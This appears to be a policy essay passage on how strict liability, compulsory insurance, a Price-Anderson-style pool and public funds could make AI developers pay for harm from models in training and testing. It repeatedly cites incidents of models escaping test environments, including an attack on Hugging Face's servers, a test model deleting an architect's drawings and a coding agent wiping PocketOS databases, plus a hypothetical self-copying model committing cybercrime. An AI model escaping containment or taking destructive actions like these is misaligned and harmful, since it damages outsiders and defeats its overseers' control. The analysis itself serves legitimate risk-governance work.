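
A hypothetical example shows how these rules could change a developer's decisions. A company is about to test a model's hacking ability. The model has a 2% chance of escaping and causing $500 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $10 million. For $2 million, the company could hire a team to attack the test environment first and fix the weaknesses it finds, which would cut the chance to 1% and reduce the expected loss by $5 million. The company ought to take this precaution because it costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent.

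Suppose the company expects to pay only a fifth of any damage, because many victims never discover who harmed them. The precaution then costs the company $2 million but saves it only $1 million, so the company skips it.

American judges often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. On that test, skipping a $2 million precaution that would prevent an average of $5 million in losses is clearly negligent. If victims can find the company and prove the omission, it has to pay for those losses. But a court has to know that such a team could have found the flaw. If the precaution is new, or the records are confusing, the claim fails and the company saves the $2 million.

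The table gives the company's expected costs, assuming that it can pay any award and, in the last three rows, that victims can identify it.

| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays a fifth of all damage | $2 million | $3 million | Skips it |
| Negligence, and the court can see what was missing | $5 million | $2 million | Takes it |
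| Negligence, and the court cannot see it | Nothing | $2 million | Skips it |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $7 million | Takes it |

Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing for the remaining 1% risk, so strangers bear the $5 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, the company bears that too. If the test results are worth $6 million to the company, then after paying for the precaution it gains $4 million by testing under negligence but loses $1 million under strict liability. Under strict liability, it would therefore cancel the test or look for a safer way to learn the same thing.

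Sometimes it would be better for the test to go ahead. It might reveal software flaws that hospitals and banks could then repair, which might be worth $3 million to them. The total benefit would then be $9 million against a total cost of $7 million, but the company would still cancel because it would earn only $6 million. In such cases, Weil proposes subsidising the public benefit directly, with grants or prizes, while the developer keeps paying for the harm. Here, a grant of slightly more than $1 million would be enough.

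### Objections to strict liability

Ball is sceptical of tort law as a way to govern frontier development, but most of his argument concerns customers who misuse a released model. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. To show how far liability for misuse could extend, he imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the apes human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything that anyone later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

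That argument is a good reason for caution about holding developers strictly liable for fraud or violence by their users, but it does not apply to a developer's own test. Ball himself wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if a model under test escaped and began defrauding people online. He and Weil disagree less about the Hugging Face attack than about almost everything that happens after release, though Ball did not say that OpenAI should pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

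Some of his other criticisms apply before release too. He notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. In a US government programme that compensates people injured by vaccines, about 85% reaches them. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they give other companies little guidance, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China.

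Strict liability would reduce one of these costs, because lawyers would no longer need to argue about what a careful AI company does. That is likely to be the most expensive question in a negligence case. Lawyers would still have to argue about causation and the size of the loss.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability could discourage innovation, that lawsuits cannot deal with very large harms, and that legal doctrine develops too slowly for this technology. Replying in his 2024 article, Weil agrees that courts are slow and wants legislatures to announce the rule in advance. On innovation, he argues that regulators can require only the precautions they already know about, whereas a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to invent better ones. Negligence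 lacks this advantage because a company that follows established practice has usually done enough to avoid liability.

This reply assumes that developers want to find out about their accidents, but a developer that must pay for every break-in may prefer not to look. A commenter on Weil's summary raised the related worry that liability could reduce small early accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes that developers might get good at eliminating the warning signs while doing little about the underlying danger. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor tests and tell victims.

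Strict liability could also discourage useful testing. Tests like the one in July measure how well a model can hack, which a developer ought to know before customers use it. If developers were strictly liable for accidents in testing but rarely liable for what a released model helps customers do, the cheapest course would be to test less and release sooner. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the tests, so that developers could not avoid the liability by skipping them.

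The case for strict liability is strongest for a narrow rule that would make a developer pay for any harm its model does, during training, testing or internal use, on computers it has no permission to enter. No customer is involved, so Ball's comparison with the electricity company does not apply, and the developer is the only party that can prevent the harm. The statute would have to cover repair costs and lost business data, or it would exclude Hugging Face and the architect for the same reasons that existing law may. The architect would then need to prove only that the developer's model deleted her drawings and what they were worth. She would still have to find the developer, and it would have to be able to pay.

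## Insurance and compensation when the developer cannot pay

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm its model causes, but the developer cannot pay more than it has. If the damages bankrupt it, the victims share whatever is left. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The limit on what it can pay also affects how careful the company is before any harm occurs.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $5 million. If the precaution cost $12 million a year, the company would skip it, even under strict liability.

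### How compulsory insurance would work

A government could require the company to buy liability insurance, which pays people the company harms up to a fixed limit. The company would then pay for part of the risk of a catastrophe every year through its premium. In the table, the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, and the company's own assets go to the victims once the insurance runs out.

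| Compulsory cover | What victims receive of the $100 billion | Company's expected cost per year | What it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $12 billion | $12 million | $6 million |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | $30 million | $15 million |

With $20 billion of cover, the $12 million precaution is worth taking if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium. The victims would still lose $70 billion.

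Real premiums for such a new risk would be much higher. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) reports from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6 to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, while the expected payout at a 0.1% risk would be only $300,000. The difference shows how unsure insurers are. If a company pays the same high premium however careful it is, it gains nothing by being more careful.

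Insurers can also inspect companies that apply for cover. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a customer's AI models for vulnerabilities and checks the customer's risk management against international standards before offering cover, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses some risks, including medical diagnosis. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. It might require an AI developer to have a team try to break out of the test environment before each hacking test.

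If the law forbids a developer to train or test without insurance, an insurer can stop the work by refusing cover. The insurer, a private company, would then have a power like a government's power to refuse a permit, and it might refuse cover because the risk is unfamiliar rather than because the developer is careless.

Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally liable. If Hugging Face cannot recover the cost of rebuilding its servers under negligence law, OpenAI's insurer does not have to pay for it.

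### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' prices, inspections and policy conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He draws on economic theory and the history of other insurance markets, and does not try to measure the effect for AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from compulsory insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

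Insurers can improve matters only if companies are otherwise taking too little care. This is more common when a rare disaster injures strangers than when a product injures its buyers, who can stop buying it. Trout's example of such a disaster is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He published the example seven months before the Hugging Face attack.

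The insurer also needs a reason to make an effort. Trout finds that insurers give more attention to a few large policies than to thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get the most attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for catastrophic spills and leaks appears to have reduced them, but cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes made it worse.

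Clear and strict liability also encourages insurers to prevent accidents rather than help customers escape blame for them. Insurers can save money either way, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information about a breach. Hiding information would be especially harmful with AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Under negligence rules, a single insurer for the whole industry might resist better safety practices, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do, and one company's improvements could make the others look negligent.

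Trout decides here that insolvency is not the main reason for compulsory insurance, although he had previously presented it as such. He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a sum that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay themselves. Smaller developers such as Mistral probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI looks richer now. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But a company cannot pay claims with its valuation, and investors might refuse to provide the money to cover a disaster.

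He expects insurers to do more about three other problems. Developers are racing for market share, they neglect safety research that would also benefit their rivals, and their founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

His proposal would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, each with about $2 billion or more of cover against catastrophes named in the law. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, he wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If no mutual formed, the government would make insurance companies offer cover jointly.

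A $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of a $100 billion loss, and the largest developers could pay $2 billion without insurance. The proposal is more useful as a way to create expert inspectors whose employer loses money when a test goes wrong. A mutual's weakness in that role is that the developers would own it. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would share the cost of their accidents, but they might also agree on lenient rules when they were all in a hurry.

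### The nuclear power model

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended to the end of 2065, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024).

The Act requires each plant site to carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers currently offer (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay into this pool only after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, so it could raise about $15 billion. If that might not be enough, owners can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

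These sums total a little over $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability, and if the pool runs out, Congress must consider whether the victims need further relief. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

Nuclear insurers have a good record of judging the risk. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

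On 13 October 2026 a Congressional Internet Caucus panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, with the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports experts' concerns that insurers would struggle to set a price because AI changes so quickly, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

Parts of the Act would work for AI. Congress could require developers to have insurance before they start testing, just as it requires licensed nuclear plants to have it. The Act also directs claims to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), similarly recommends making the developer alone liable for AI catastrophes, without proof of fault, up to a cap. Someone injured in a test that a contractor had set up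 could then claim directly from the developer.

The pool is harder to copy because there are few frontier developers. If six companies each owed $158 million, they would raise $948 million. Raising $15 billion would take $2.5 billion from each, and they would owe it just after a disaster that might have frightened their investors. If several had been running software with the same flaw, they might also face their own claims at the same time.

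Because the nuclear pool collects money only after an accident, it also gives plant operators less reason to check on one another beforehand. Trout notes that they did not create a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An annual premium would give AI developers a reason to check on one another sooner.

A direct copy of the Act might not have helped Hugging Face, because the Act covers claims for personal injury and property damage, and Hugging Face lost mainly private data and staff time.

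### What current policies cover

A company that an AI agent breaks into may already be insured against the loss. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. They may pay for the investigation, data recovery and lost business. Insurers have not yet widely added AI exclusions that would prevent a victim like Hugging Face from claiming. An insurer that pays can usually take over its customer's claim against whoever caused the loss, so a developer might face a lawsuit even if the victim does not want to sue.

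The developer's own insurance position is weaker. Stewarts says the developer's cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on someone else unless it covers "system failure" and the facts fit the policy's definition of that term. Insurance for professional mistakes may pay, but generally only if the claimant alleges that the developer did something wrong.

General liability policies are becoming narrower. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can choose whether to use it, and Insurance News reports that one lawyer expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real sign of how many do.

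By contrast, some cyber insurers now expressly cover AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes an accident in April 2026 in which a coding agent used by PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's databases. Because the agent used valid credentials, there may have been no unauthorised access for the insurer to cover.

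Munich Re and several start-ups sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Those sums might cover a small break-in but not a catastrophe. Trout points out that existing policies also almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

It is unsettled whether a developer's insurance covers models in testing. The victim's own cyber policy should be little affected by whether the model was in testing, because it depends on what happened to the victim's systems. But a developer's policy that covers only mistakes in work for clients might not cover a prototype, which has no clients. After the July attack, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording for autonomous agents. These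 insurers could remove much of the doubt by stating whether a policy covers training, testing and internal use.

### Too little data, too many victims at once, and caps

Insurers normally estimate a risk from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Trout argues that insurers can still cope with a danger they have recognised, even if they cannot measure it well, and the nuclear record supports him. They do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

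He also argues, correctly, that a rough premium based on the size of a company's operations would make rapid expansion more expensive. But such a premium would not reward a developer for isolating its tests properly. Inspections would only partly make up for this, because models change much faster than reactors.

Losses that strike many people at once threaten insurers more than isolated losses do. An insurer can use the premiums of thousands of drivers to pay for one crash, but not if they all crash on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance in the low tens of billions of dollars, and describes larger disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure,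 as nearly impossible to insure.

Capping a developer's liability makes it easier to insure, but can also act as a subsidy. Suppose a company with $300 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Its expected liability is $100 million a year without a cap, but only $20 million with a cap of $20 billion, and the victims or the public bear the rest of the expected loss.

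Trout's 2024 paper answers that insolvency already caps what a company can lose, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay more than it does now. This is true of the company with $10 billion in assets, whose expected cost would double from $10 million to $20 million, but not of a company rich enough to pay more than the cap. Legislators could set a higher cap for richer companies, but private insurers could not cover a cap high enough for Alphabet.

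### A public compensation fund

A public fund could pay victims even if the developer were bankrupt or nobody could identify it. The United States has such a fund for oil spills, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil.

Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. He would accept them only alongside strict regulation. The fund could reduce the problem by reclaiming its payments from any developer it could identify, though it would recover little from a bankrupt one.

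A fund might be better than compulsory insurance for the architect whose drawings a test model deleted. An insurer would pay her only after she had found the developer and established that it was liable. A fund could pay once she showed that an AI agent had probably deleted her files, though this would still be difficult to show if all she had was an empty folder. The fund would also need a rule for attacks by criminals using AI, or it could pay for a large share of ordinary cybercrime.

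How a legislature financed the fund would determine which developers paid into it. A charge on the computing power used for training and testing would be the closest equivalent to the tax on oil. Unlike a sales tax, it would also apply to a laboratory that sells nothing.

When losses are too large for private insurers, the government is likely to pay for much of the relief, whether or not it has planned to. Trout suggests that it could charge developers for this protection in advance, according to the risk each creates. The government would then have to estimate those risks itself, with no better record of past losses than insurers have.
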